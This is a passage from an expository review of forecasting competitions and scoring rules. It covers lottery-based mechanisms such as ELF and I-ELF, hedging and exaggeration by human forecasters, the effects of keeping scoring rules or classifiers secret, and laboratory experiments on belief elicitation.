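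Adding contestants can lead every forecaster to report 0 or 1. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which all forecasters hold the same beliefs and care only about winning. Suppose ten of them forecast one event with a probability of 0.7. In equilibrium, seven report 1 and three report 0, which gives each a 10% chance of winning. Anyone who switched from 1 to 0 would win only 7.5% of the time, and anyone who reported a probability in between would never win.

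The paper proves that when the number of forecasters exceeds 1 divided by the probability of the least likely outcome, every forecaster reports only zeros and ones in any equilibrium without randomized strategies. In this example, that requires at least four forecasters. Ten fair coin flips have 1,024 equally likely combinations of outcomes, so the proof requires at least 1,025 forecasters.

### Averaging exaggerated forecasts

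The average report in the ten-person example is exactly 0.7, even though nobody reports 0.7. An organisation that only wants the average may therefore lose little from the contest, and in some cases it can gain. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) analyses contests in which forecasters estimate an unknown quantity, such as next month's sales, and the closest estimate wins. Each forecaster sees one shared signal and one private signal. In equilibrium, forecasters exaggerate their private information, and the average of their estimates is more accurate than the average of honest ones.

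The gain arises because honest forecasters all rely on the shared signal, so averaging their forecasts does not cancel its error. Suppose ten forecasters each see the shared signal and one private signal, have no other information, and every signal has an independent error with a variance of 1. An honest forecaster weights the two signals equally, and the average of the ten estimates has an expected squared error of 0.275. If each forecaster gave 70% of the weight to the private signal, the individual estimates would be worse, but the expected squared error of their average would fall to 0.139.

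The finding concerns simple averages of single-number estimates from forecasters who know how the signals are structured. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports. Errors that cancel only in the average also don't help an organisation decide which individual to hire.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

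A contest is deterministic if the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest on yes-or-no events can make honesty strictly best for every belief. If there is one event and all the rivals say 50%, a forecaster's report can have only four results: she never wins, she always wins, she wins only if the event happens, or she wins only if it does not. So among any five reports, at least two win in exactly the same cases. If her belief matches one of those two, she does equally well by reporting the other.

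With m events, there are 2^m combinations of outcomes and 2^(2^m) sets of combinations in which a forecaster could win. That number is finite, while the number of possible reports is infinite, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. This only rules out a deterministic contest that gives forecasters a strict reason to be honest. A deterministic contest can still give nobody a reason to lie, for example by always awarding the prize to the same person.

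Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner at random, with better chances for better scores. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, scores each forecast with a strictly proper rule scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier loss. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The comparison with the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who used it to set payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. In ELF it makes the chances add up to 1, and the limits on the scores keep every chance from falling below zero. The organiser then draws the winner. For Alice, Bob and Charlie, the chances are these:

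| Forecaster | Report | Score if the event happens | Chance if it happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.75 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.99 | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie | 0.1 | 0.19 | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

Alice had no chance of winning under the best-total rule, but she now has the highest chance of any forecaster. Saying 0 or 1 would lower it to 30.3%. In the formula, a forecaster's report affects only her own score, and her chance of winning rises linearly with that score, so she maximizes her chance by maximizing her expected score. In the earlier two-person example, the forecaster whose true estimate is 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports it honestly and a 49.4% chance if she says 0.95.

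Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would bring back the incentive to misreport. For example, if a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and her only rival reports 1, she has a 71% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 74% chance by reporting 0.8.

A lottery for a single prize also avoids the problem that risk aversion causes with Brier payments. A forecaster either wins the prize or does not, so even a risk-averse one wants the highest chance of winning.

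ELF often picks the wrong person. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of forecasters, so in a field of 100 the best forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. Adding events doesn't raise this limit, because ELF averages each forecaster's chances across them. Witkowski and colleagues consider contests with one event and two forecasters that treat both forecasters alike and whose winning chances vary smoothly with the reports. They prove that no strictly honest contest of this kind can pick the better forecaster more often than ELF does without sometimes favouring the worse one.

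Their second mechanism, I-ELF, avoids the ceiling by running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie repeat their forecasts for many independent events, each with a true probability of 0.5. Alice has a 38.7% chance of winning each lottery, and the others have 30.7% each. She wins the prize about 74% of the time after 100 events and more than 99% of the time after 1,000.

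Under I-ELF, a forecaster who believes the events are independent maximizes her chance of the prize only by reporting her true beliefs. She can treat each event separately, because improving her chance in any one lottery improves her chance of the prize. Elections held on the same day might not be independent, because a single polling error could affect them all.

The organisation with the panel could also use I-ELF to choose several contracts to renew, by ranking forecasters on the number of lotteries they win. Honest reporting remains strictly best as long as forecasters prefer higher ranks. If the organisation also pays forecasters according to their Brier scores, honest reporting is best for both the payment and the chance of renewal.

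### How many events the lotteries need

I-ELF's randomness makes it harder to find the best forecaster. If Alice, Bob and Charlie are honest, choosing the forecaster with the best total score correctly identifies Alice as the best more than 99.9% of the time after 100 events, compared with 74% for I-ELF. The difference grows with the number of forecasters, because I-ELF awards only one point per event and more forecasters compete for it.

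Frongillo and colleagues proposed an alternative based on online learning, a branch of machine learning that includes methods for choosing repeatedly among advisers. The method, called multiplicative weights, gives each forecaster a chance of winning proportional to

e^(η × total score),

where the organiser sets η. A large η almost always picks the top scorer, while an η of zero picks at random. If η is small, one forecast can change a forecaster's chance of winning only slightly, and over so small a range the chance is nearly a straight line in her score. She then does best by reporting almost exactly what she believes. For any η below ¼, reports more than 4η away from her belief are worse than some other report, whatever her rivals do.

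The paper also calculates how many events are enough to find a good forecaster. It measures a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared gap between her beliefs and the true probabilities. The table gives the number of events that guarantees, with 95% probability, a winner whose inaccuracy is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's:

| Method | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
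|---|---|---|---|
| Best total, if everyone is honest | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| I-ELF | 30,000 | 440,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 120,000 | 170,000 | 210,000 |

I-ELF's requirement grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters, while the other two requirements grow only with the logarithm of that number. The table uses an η of 0.0025 for multiplicative weights, which keeps forecasters' reports within 0.01 of their beliefs.

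All these figures are worst-case guarantees, and easier contests need far fewer events, as with Alice's 1,000 lotteries. Still, the margin of 0.1 is generous. A forecaster who says 50% for events with true probabilities of 20% and 80% has an inaccuracy of only 0.09, so she would count as good enough even against a perfect forecaster. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would multiply every figure by 100. By comparison, a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games had 442 entries and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events.

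Some organisers choose a forecaster before each event, using the results so far. Multiplicative weights also work in this setting, and the average loss from following the chosen forecasters approaches that of the best forecaster's honest beliefs. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends I-ELF to this setting so that honest reporting is strictly best even for forecasters who plan many rounds ahead.

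Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no meaningful contest that had used either kind of lottery, and they think organisers' dislike of randomness is an important reason. They attribute much of the trouble to chance in the outcomes. For example, a forecaster who sensibly gives an event a 6% probability gets a terrible score if it happens. Their deterministic method, also called WOMAC, instead scores each forecaster by the squared distance between her forecasts and the average forecast of the most accurate other forecasters.

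Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past competitions, one with 1,683 people and 50 questions and the other with 304 people and 58 questions. In both, people's WOMAC scores on some questions predicted their Brier losses on other questions better than their earlier Brier losses did. This is good evidence that WOMAC helps identify skill, but past data cannot show how people would report if WOMAC decided the prize. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when a contest scores people against the true probabilities. They have no such proof for scoring against an average of peers' forecasts, and because WOMAC is deterministic, it cannot make honesty strictly best for every belief.

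### Whether many events restore honesty

Under the best-total rule, a forecaster who is far ahead can have reason to report dishonestly even over many events, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Organisers who keep the rule often assume that luck averages out over many events and that exaggeration stops helping. The paper traces this belief to remarks such as the statistician David Aldous's that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'".

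In one example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is either p or 1 − p. The others know only that these two values are equally likely, so they give every event a 50% chance. Suppose p is 0.1. If the informed forecaster is honest, she gives the likelier outcome 90% each time, while each rival has a Brier loss of 0.25 on every event. Her average loss is lower than theirs as long as the less likely outcome occurs in fewer than 30% of the events. If she says 70% instead, she stays ahead as long as it occurs in fewer than 40%. Her expected loss rises from 0.09 to 0.13, but she wins whenever honest forecasts would have won, and in some other cases as well.

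With 12 events, hedging in this way raises her chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%. It works for the same reason as hedging under a lenient pass mark. A forecaster with a comfortable lead can lose only through bad luck, and less extreme reports reduce the effect of luck on her score.

The general proof allows the rivals to deviate a little from 50%. Let ε be the largest typical gap between reports and beliefs, measured as the square root of the average squared gap, and let p* be the point halfway between p and ½. Monroe and colleagues show that if everyone's reports stay within ε of their beliefs, the leader does strictly better by moving to p*, provided there are at least 21 events and

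ε < ½ − √(p*(1 − p*)) − 2/√m.

When relatively few events turn out against the odds, the hedged forecasts beat every rival's. When more do, the hedged forecasts still have a lower loss than the leader's original forecasts. Hedging therefore sometimes wins a contest that the original forecasts would have lost, and never the reverse. No equilibrium can keep every forecaster within ε of honesty, and this result holds for larger values of ε when there are more events.

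For a p of 0.1, p* is 0.3, and the right-hand side becomes positive only at about 2,300 events. In a contest that long, an honest leader whose rivals all say 50% would lose with a probability below 10^−150. The theorem disproves the belief as a mathematical claim, but the gain from hedging is far too small to influence a person with any other reason to be honest. At $100 per point of Brier score, for example, moving a forecast from 90% to 70% would cost that person $4 per event on average. The gain can matter in short contests, where the lead is less secure.

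Monroe and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result for two well-matched rivals. A forecaster stays close to her beliefs if, from her point of view, these conditions hold:

- The gap between her score and her rival's on each event is uncertain, with a variance above some fixed minimum, and its distribution is smooth.
- The gap between their total scores has a standard deviation above 4, whatever she reports.
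- Honesty gives her at least a moderate chance of winning, and no report makes her a strong favourite. Her chance must stay roughly between 20% and 80%.

Monroe and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the curve that relates a forecaster's score to her chance of winning. Over many events, the gap between two forecasters' total scores roughly follows a bell curve. When the rivals are close, each extra point near the middle of that curve raises her chance of winning by nearly the same amount. The contest then rewards her almost in proportion to her score, as multiplicative weights do by design. The largest misreport worth making shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of events, so halving it takes about 16 times as many events.

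The better forecaster also tends to become more likely to win as the number of events grows. Suppose one forecaster's expected Brier loss is lower by 0.005 per event, and the difference between the two forecasters' scores on a single event has a standard deviation of 0.2. The better forecaster wins about 69% of the time after 400 events and 84% after 1,600. The 84% figure is outside the range the proof covers. Approximate honesty therefore needs enough events to make the totals uncertain in the right way, but not so many that the winner becomes obvious.

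The proof does not extend to contests with more forecasters. A forecaster with many equally skilled rivals has to beat the luckiest of them, so she is usually behind the score she needs and has a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues expect this to be usual in real contests, and note that it fits the accounts of winners who admitted to exaggerating. They still conjecture that, with enough events, there is an equilibrium in which the forecaster with the best total is one of the best forecasters, even if the winning probabilities are distorted.

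They also suggest that organisers reveal less on public leaderboards during a contest. A contestant who does not know whether she is far ahead or far behind cannot tell whether hedging or exaggerating would help her.

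## Keeping the scoring rule secret in theory

A contestant who cannot see the standings still knows how the organiser will score her. An organisation could also keep the scoring rule secret, hoping that forecasters who cannot tell which misreport would improve their score will report what they believe. Whether they do depends on what they suspect the rule is.

### Guessing between a proper and an improper rule

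Suppose a forecaster thinks the organisation uses either the Brier score or the linear score, and gives the Brier score a probability of q. She has to report before she finds out, so she picks the report with the highest expected score, allowing for her uncertainty about both the event and the rule. Apart from a term she cannot change, she maximizes

−q(r − p)² + (1 − q)[pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

Dividing by q, which does not change the best report, turns this into the earlier problem of Brier pay combined with selection by the linear score, with k equal to (1 − q)/q. Her best report is then

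r = p + ((1 − q)/q)(p − ½),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 when the formula goes outside that range. Doubt about the rule therefore has the same effect on her as a known bonus for exaggerating.

| Probability she gives to the Brier score | Report at a belief of 0.7 | Reports certainty for beliefs above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.975 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |

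Her report depends only on which rule she suspects is in force. If the organisation uses the linear score, secrecy helps, because with a q of 0.8 she reports 0.75, whereas she would report certainty if she knew the rule. If the organisation uses the Brier score, secrecy does harm. With a q of 0.5 she reports 0.9 instead of the 0.7 she would report if she knew, which lowers her expected score and gives the organisation a worse forecast.

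The size of the shift also depends on the scale she expects. Brier's original formula doubles every penalty, so if she expects that version and q is 0.5, she reports 0.8 instead of 0.9.

Secrecy can look attractive when most rules are proper. Suppose eight of ten organisations use the Brier score, two use the linear score, and forecasters know these proportions. If all ten keep their rules secret, a forecaster who believes 0.7 misreports by 0.05 to each of them. If all ten disclose their rules, she reports honestly to the eight that use the Brier score and misreports by 0.3 to the two that use the linear score. The average squared gap between report and belief is 0.0025 under secrecy and 0.018 under disclosure.

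But the arrangement is fragile, because each of the eight organisations that use a Brier score would get better forecasts by announcing it, if forecasters believed the announcement. Once all eight had announced, forecasters could infer that the other two used the linear score. They would then give those two only forecasts of 0% or 100%, so the two organisations would do better to change their rule than to hide it.

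### Uncertainty among proper rules

If the forecaster is unsure only about which strictly proper rule applies, secrecy gives her no reason to misreport, because a weighted average of strictly proper rules is also strictly proper. Some of the candidate rules can be only weakly proper, as long as she gives a positive probability to at least one strictly proper rule.

Secrecy can even turn a set of weakly proper rules into a strictly proper one. In the earlier example of ovarian tumours, a doctor who knows that the evaluator uses a 10% threshold has no reason to distinguish a 20% risk from a 90% risk. Now suppose the evaluator draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and reveals it only after the doctor has reported. A missed malignancy incurs a penalty of 1 − t, and a false alarm incurs a penalty of t. If the tumour is benign, a report of r is penalised by t for every threshold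 below r, which averages r²/2. If it is malignant, the report is penalised by 1 − t for every threshold above r, which averages (1 − r)²/2. The doctor's average penalty is therefore half the Brier loss. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) uses the general form of this construction, in which other distributions of the threshold produce the other proper rules.

Whether a secret threshold leads the doctor to report honestly depends on how the two errors are weighted. Suppose the evaluator hides the threshold in the same way but awards one point for every correct call. A report of r then counts as a call of "malignant" with probability r, so it is correct with probability r if the tumour is malignant and 1 − r if it is benign. This is the linear score, and the doctor does best by reporting 0 or 1.

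The doctor also has to believe that the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range. If she is sure that it lies between 5% and 15%, all reports above 15% earn the same score, and she again has no reason to distinguish 20% from 90%.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) finds another use for partial secrecy, in cases where the forecaster's belief is a range. She may believe only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. One report may then have a better expected score if the chance is 50% and another if it is 70%, so she can't rank them. Singh and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can give her a strict incentive to report the range honestly if she knows nothing about how the decision-maker will use it.

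Full disclosure does not solve this problem either. If the forecaster knows that the decision-maker will act on the midpoint, she does just as well by reporting 60%, or 55% to 65%, as by reporting her true range. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker announce only a probability distribution over ways of weighting the ends of the range, and draw the weights after she reports. A false range would lead to the wrong probability for almost every draw, so reporting the true range becomes strictly best. The proof assumes that she judges her own prospects with the same weights the decision-maker draws, which is a strong assumption about someone who could not settle on a single probability.

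### Single-number forecasts

Secrecy does more damage when the forecast is a single number, such as next month's sales. All strictly proper rules agree on the best probability to report, but reasonable scores for single numbers disagree about the best number. Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome will be 0 with a probability of 60% and 10 with a probability of 40%. Her expected losses are these:

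| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.8 |

The forecaster minimises her expected squared error by reporting the mean of her distribution, which is 4, and her expected absolute error by reporting the median, which is 0. If the organisation asks only for her "best" forecast, wanting to be honest does not help her choose between the mean and the median.

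Maximizing her expected score gives her a compromise that depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If she thinks the two measures are equally likely, her best report is 3.9, but it becomes 0 if the organisation records the same quantity in thousands, because a larger unit shrinks squared errors far more than absolute errors.

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly an undisclosed score can treat a skilled forecaster. He simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A statistician who knew how the price was generated forecast its true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. Gneiting compared them on four common measures, including two that divide the absolute error by the outcome (absolute percentage error) or by the forecast (relative error). He then added a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who also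 knew the measure:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beat the ordinary statistician on two measures and the optimist beat her on one, although neither used any information about the market. The informed statistician won or tied on all four. She reported about 0.46 times the mean when scored by absolute error, 2.37 times the mean when scored by relative error, and practically zero every day when scored by absolute percentage error. Disclosing the measure thus lets a skilled forecaster win even when she has to report a useless forecast to do so.

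Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either disclose the score in advance, so that forecasters can work out the best number to report, or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the median, and use a score for which that quantity is the best report. Evaluators often did neither. Gneiting found 32 papers from 2008 in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that evaluated forecasts by an average error. Of these, 21 used squared error, 10 absolute error and 8 absolute percentage error, with some papers using several.

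An evaluator who names the quantity it wants can keep some details of the score secret. Many scores besides squared error are lowest on average when the forecaster reports the mean, so a forecaster who knows that the organisation wants the mean does not need to know which of them it uses. The harmless uncertainty about which proper rule applies is a special case, since a probability is the mean of an outcome coded as 1 or 0. But this does not work for every quantity, because no score has its best report at the conditional value-at-risk, a popular financial measure of the average loss in the worst cases.

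Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, considers it honest to adjust a number to suit the score, because a forecaster who has a whole probability distribution in mind must summarize it somehow, and the measure determines which summary she should report. He also describes an evaluation that disclosure would make worse. If evaluators check forecasts only after extreme events, a forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate the chance of a crisis, since nobody will hold the warning against her if no crisis comes. Tichy's solution is to group forecasts by what they predicted instead of by what happened, and to tell forecasters so.

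People who use single-number forecasts also need to know what the numbers mean. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, developed a way to infer this from past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose the outcome falls below the forecast 70% of the time, and nothing the forecaster knew in advance predicts when it will. Each forecast then behaves like the value she thinks the outcome has a 70% chance of staying below. They applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and a European weather centre's forecasts of rainfall in London. Both sets of forecasts tended to overstate when extreme values seemed likely.

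The method assumes that forecasters make the best use of their information. It cannot distinguish the mean from the median if the forecasters' distributions are symmetric, because the two are then equal. It also cannot identify the score that forecasters had in mind, since many scores have the same best report.

### Fixing the rule before the events

A secret rule also makes it easier for the evaluator to cheat. In Gneiting's simulation, an evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could have declared any of the three original forecasters the winner. The earlier rankings of ten forecasters showed that the choice matters even among strictly proper rules. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, therefore argue that an evaluator must specify the score before looking at the data. They add that the evaluator should disclose it to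 the forecasters beforehand, for transparency and to encourage truthful forecasts.

Fixing the scoring rule in advance and telling forecasters what it is are separate safeguards. An organisation could leave a sealed copy of its rule with an outsider before the events and open it afterwards. That would stop it from choosing the winner later, but forecasters would still have to guess what to report.

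An evaluator who did not fix a scoring rule in advance can sometimes show that the choice of proper rule did not affect which forecaster came out ahead. Ehm and colleagues compare two forecasters' average losses at every possible decision threshold. If one forecaster does better at all of them, she also does better under every proper rule, and the evaluator can establish this by checking a finite number of thresholds. If each forecaster does better at some thresholds, some proper rules favour one and some favour the other, so the evaluator's choice could have decided the result.

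### Secrecy as a way to balance effort

The best argument for secrecy concerns effort more than honesty. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they could not know which parts an examination would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models this idea with an employer and a worker who divides his effort between two tasks.

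Suppose an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks but sees only a noisy measure of his performance on each. One task is slightly easier for the worker, and only he knows which. A unit of effort on the harder task is as burdensome to him as λ units on the easier one, where λ is 1.1. If the employer announces equal pay for both tasks, he puts all his effort into the easier one, however small the difference.

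Paying 10% more for the harder task would make him willing to work on both, but the employer does not know which task that is. If she guesses wrong, the bonus goes to the task he already prefers. She could offer a choice of contracts instead, but the worker may choose the one meant for somebody with the opposite strengths. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced contracts with pay proportional to performance can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

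Now suppose the employer promises to toss a coin after the work is done and to pay for only one of the tasks. A worker who neglects a task risks earning very little, and he can protect himself by making his efforts more equal. Let a measure his aversion to risk and β his pay per unit of performance. When he works on both tasks, the gap between his efforts is

ln λ / (aβ).

With a λ of 1.1 and a β of 1, his efforts are these:

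| Aversion to risk (a) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Without risk aversion, the coin has no useful effect. A worker who cares only about his average pay acts as if both tasks paid half the rate for certain, and works only on the easier one. Likewise, the forecaster who was unsure between the Brier and linear scores responded to their average. Secrecy has a further effect on behaviour only if the person dislikes the uncertainty itself.

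The employer has to pay the worker more to compensate for that uncertainty. She also exposes him to more measurement noise, because noise in two measures partly cancels out when both count. Ederer and colleagues show that an announced contract is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if he isn't risk-averse enough, or if she values balance too little relative to how much harder one task is for him than the other. When she values balance enough, the secret draw is better if the two tasks are almost equally hard for him, or if he is very risk-averse and the measures are accurate. In these limiting cases, she does almost as well as if she knew which task he found easier.

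The comparison covers only contracts in which pay is proportional to performance once the draw is known. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated announced contract could do better than the coin toss, so the advantage of secrecy lies partly in its simplicity. The secrecy is also quite limited, because the worker knows both possible payment formulas and the odds, but not the result of the draw.

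The organisation with the panel could apply the idea by using the Brier score for every question and keeping secret whether economics or election questions will count for more. Because every possible weighting is strictly proper, a forecaster who cares only about her average payment would still report honestly, but the secrecy would give her no extra reason to research both topics. It would give a risk-averse forecaster that reason, but Brier payments would also lead her to hedge. Paying by the ELF lottery of Witkowski and colleagues would stop the hedging, but it would also make her indifferent to the risk created by secret weights, so the secrecy would no longer encourage her to balance her effort.

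### Classifiers hidden from those they classify

Research on classifiers is less favourable to secrecy. A classifier sorts cases into groups, such as loan applications to approve and to deny. Applicants can try to influence the result, for example by opening or closing credit cards, and a bank may hide its classifier to prevent this. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that expects applicants to adjust their applications, sets a stricter standard to allow for it, and keeps that standard secret. Applicants estimate the standard from the decisions they see others receive. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate when applicants have to estimate the standard minus its error rate when they know it.

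A small mistake by applicants can become a large error for the bank. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and everyone above 0 deserves a loan. Each applicant is willing to raise their score by up to 2 points to get one. The bank therefore sets its cutoff at 2, which only deserving applicants will reach. If everyone knows the cutoff, the bank makes no errors.

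If applicants believe that the cutoff is 1.9, those between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to exactly 1.9 and fall short. Those already between 1.9 and 2 see no need to do anything and also fail. The bank wrongly denies 48% of all applicants, although fewer than 1% have original scores between the two cutoffs. If applicants believe that the cutoff is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the bank wrongly denies 4%.

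In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation with this kind of population, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few past decisions. The increase fell to about 30 points and levelled off once each applicant saw around 100. The researchers also simulated how borrowers would change their applications, using 20,222 records from the lending website Prosper. In that simulation, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 points when borrowers saw few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. With that many decisions to learn from, most borrowers changed the right things, but many did not change them enough.

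Secrecy also affected qualified borrowers unequally. When borrowers had seen few decisions, the bank denied about half of those it would have approved under full disclosure. People with few contacts to learn from would therefore suffer most.

Secrecy can also help the bank. The price of opacity can be negative, because applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the bank's own. The bank in the study also designed its standard for applicants who knew what it was, and could do better under secrecy if it could predict what they would believe the standard to be.

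An organisation that uses a strictly proper rule and takes reports at face value differs from the bank because it does not rely on forecasters to adjust their reports. An organisation that expects exaggeration and corrects for it, for example by reading a report of 0.8 as a belief of 0.7, is more like the bank. If it keeps its rule secret, some forecasters may not exaggerate by the amount it expects, and the correction will then distort honest reports. These errors are usually smaller than the bank's, because a forecaster's best report changes gradually with her suspicions about the rule, whereas an applicant just below a cutoff gets nothing.

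### Learning a hidden rule from feedback

A scoring rule is hard to keep secret once forecasters see their scores. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.7 and the event happens. If the organisation tells her she scored 0.70, she can recognize the linear score, because one minus the Brier loss would have been 0.91 and the logarithmic score would have been −0.36.

Converting the score into dollars at an undisclosed rate does not hide the rule for long. Suppose three events happen to which she gave 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. She can compare the two increases in her pay:

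| Rule | Increase from 0.6 to 0.7 | Increase from 0.7 to 0.8 | Second increase divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Brier | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.71 |
| Logarithmic | 0.154 | 0.134 | 0.87 |

A fixed fee and a fixed rate per point leave the last column unchanged, so three payments are enough to tell these rules apart.

Selection decisions reveal less, but forecasters can still learn from them. Suppose two colleagues forecast ten events, one saying 70% each time and the other 100%, and seven of the events happen. As in the earlier comparison, the colleague who said 100% does better under the linear score but worse under the Brier score. If the organisation always follows its score and renews only that colleague's contract, anyone who knows the forecasts can rule out the Brier score.

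If other considerations override the score in 20% of decisions, forecasters take slightly longer to learn the rule. A forecaster who starts with a q of 0.8 lowers it to 0.5 after seeing the exaggerator renewed, and her report at a belief of 0.7 rises from 0.75 to 0.90. A second such decision lowers q to 0.2, and her report rises to 1. If the organisation instead renews the colleague who said 70% both times, q rises to 0.94 and then 0.98, and her report falls to 0.71 and then 0.70. Feedback therefore removes both the benefit of hiding an improper rule and the harm of hiding a proper one. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) similarly models people who update their beliefs about a hidden decision rule from noisy observations of its output.

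People can also pool what they know. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

An evaluator could try to stay ahead by repeatedly changing the rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study this for an evaluator who judges a long series of applicants and improves the classifier along the way. Applicants do not know the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as students might prepare for last year's admission standard. Each step back in time multiplies a classifier's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

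Secrecy increases the evaluator's worst-case number of mistakes, partly because, when γ is close to 1, applicants keep responding to old classifiers long after the evaluator has replaced them. This can multiply the mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The other reason is that secrecy hides information from the evaluator. When the classifier is public, applicants who have no chance of approval leave their applications alone, so the evaluator sees them unaltered. When it is secret, some of these applicants change their applications in vain, and the evaluator cannot recover the originals. This can multiply the mistakes by a factor on the order of the largest number of different applicants who could make themselves look the same.

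Shao and colleagues prove these results for worst-case sequences of applicants and for evaluators who do not randomize, so ordinary applicants may cause fewer mistakes. The results also depend on how people respond to a rule they cannot see. Laboratory experiments can test this for human forecasters by withholding the details of payment. Developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to tell a language model the scoring rule.

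## Laboratory experiments with people

In theory, people paid by the linear score should exaggerate, and people paid by a strictly proper score should report what they believe, whether or not they know how the score works. Laboratory experiments support the first prediction, though people exaggerate less than the theory predicts. Support for the second is weaker. In one experiment, people misreported nearly twice as often when they could see exactly how a proper score would pay them.

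### Linear and proper payments compared

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, paid 48 Princeton students to forecast moves in a game where two players each choose Green or Red. One player does better if the colours match, and the other if they differ. The students first played ten rounds themselves, then watched a replay of seven pairs from an earlier experiment. After seeing a pair's first five rounds, each student stated the probability that one of the two players would choose Green in the next round, saw what happened, and went on to the following round. Each student forecast 35 moves.

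A third of the students earned the linear score in dollars, so a student who gave 60% to the colour that came up received 60 cents. Another third earned $1 minus the Brier loss, which economists call the quadratic score. The rest earned $1 plus 0.45 times the logarithmic score. A student who reported certainty in the wrong colour would have a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so Palfrey and Wang required every report, under all three rules, to lie between 10% and 90%.

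| | Logarithmic | Brier | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of reports from 50% | 10.2 points | 16.4 points | 19.4 points |
| Reports of exactly 10% or 90% | 2.5% | 19.6% | 33.2% |
| Rise in the frequency of Green per extra point of forecast | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.17 |

The last row measures calibration. A perfectly calibrated group would have a value of 1, and a group whose forecasts carried no information would have a value of 0. Under the two proper rules, the players chose Green somewhat more often when students gave it a higher probability. Under the linear rule, they chose it slightly less often. The players chose Green 37% of the time when students paid by the linear score gave it 90%, and 53% of the time when those students gave it 10%.

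The linear rule did not push every student to the limits of 10% and 90%. A student who cared only about average pay should have reported one of these limits unless she thought the colours equally likely. About 30% of reports were exactly 50% under each of the three rules, and more than a third of the reports under the linear rule were at values that the theory rules out. An evaluator who corrected for exaggeration by assuming that everyone responds fully to the incentive would therefore misjudge what many of these students believed.

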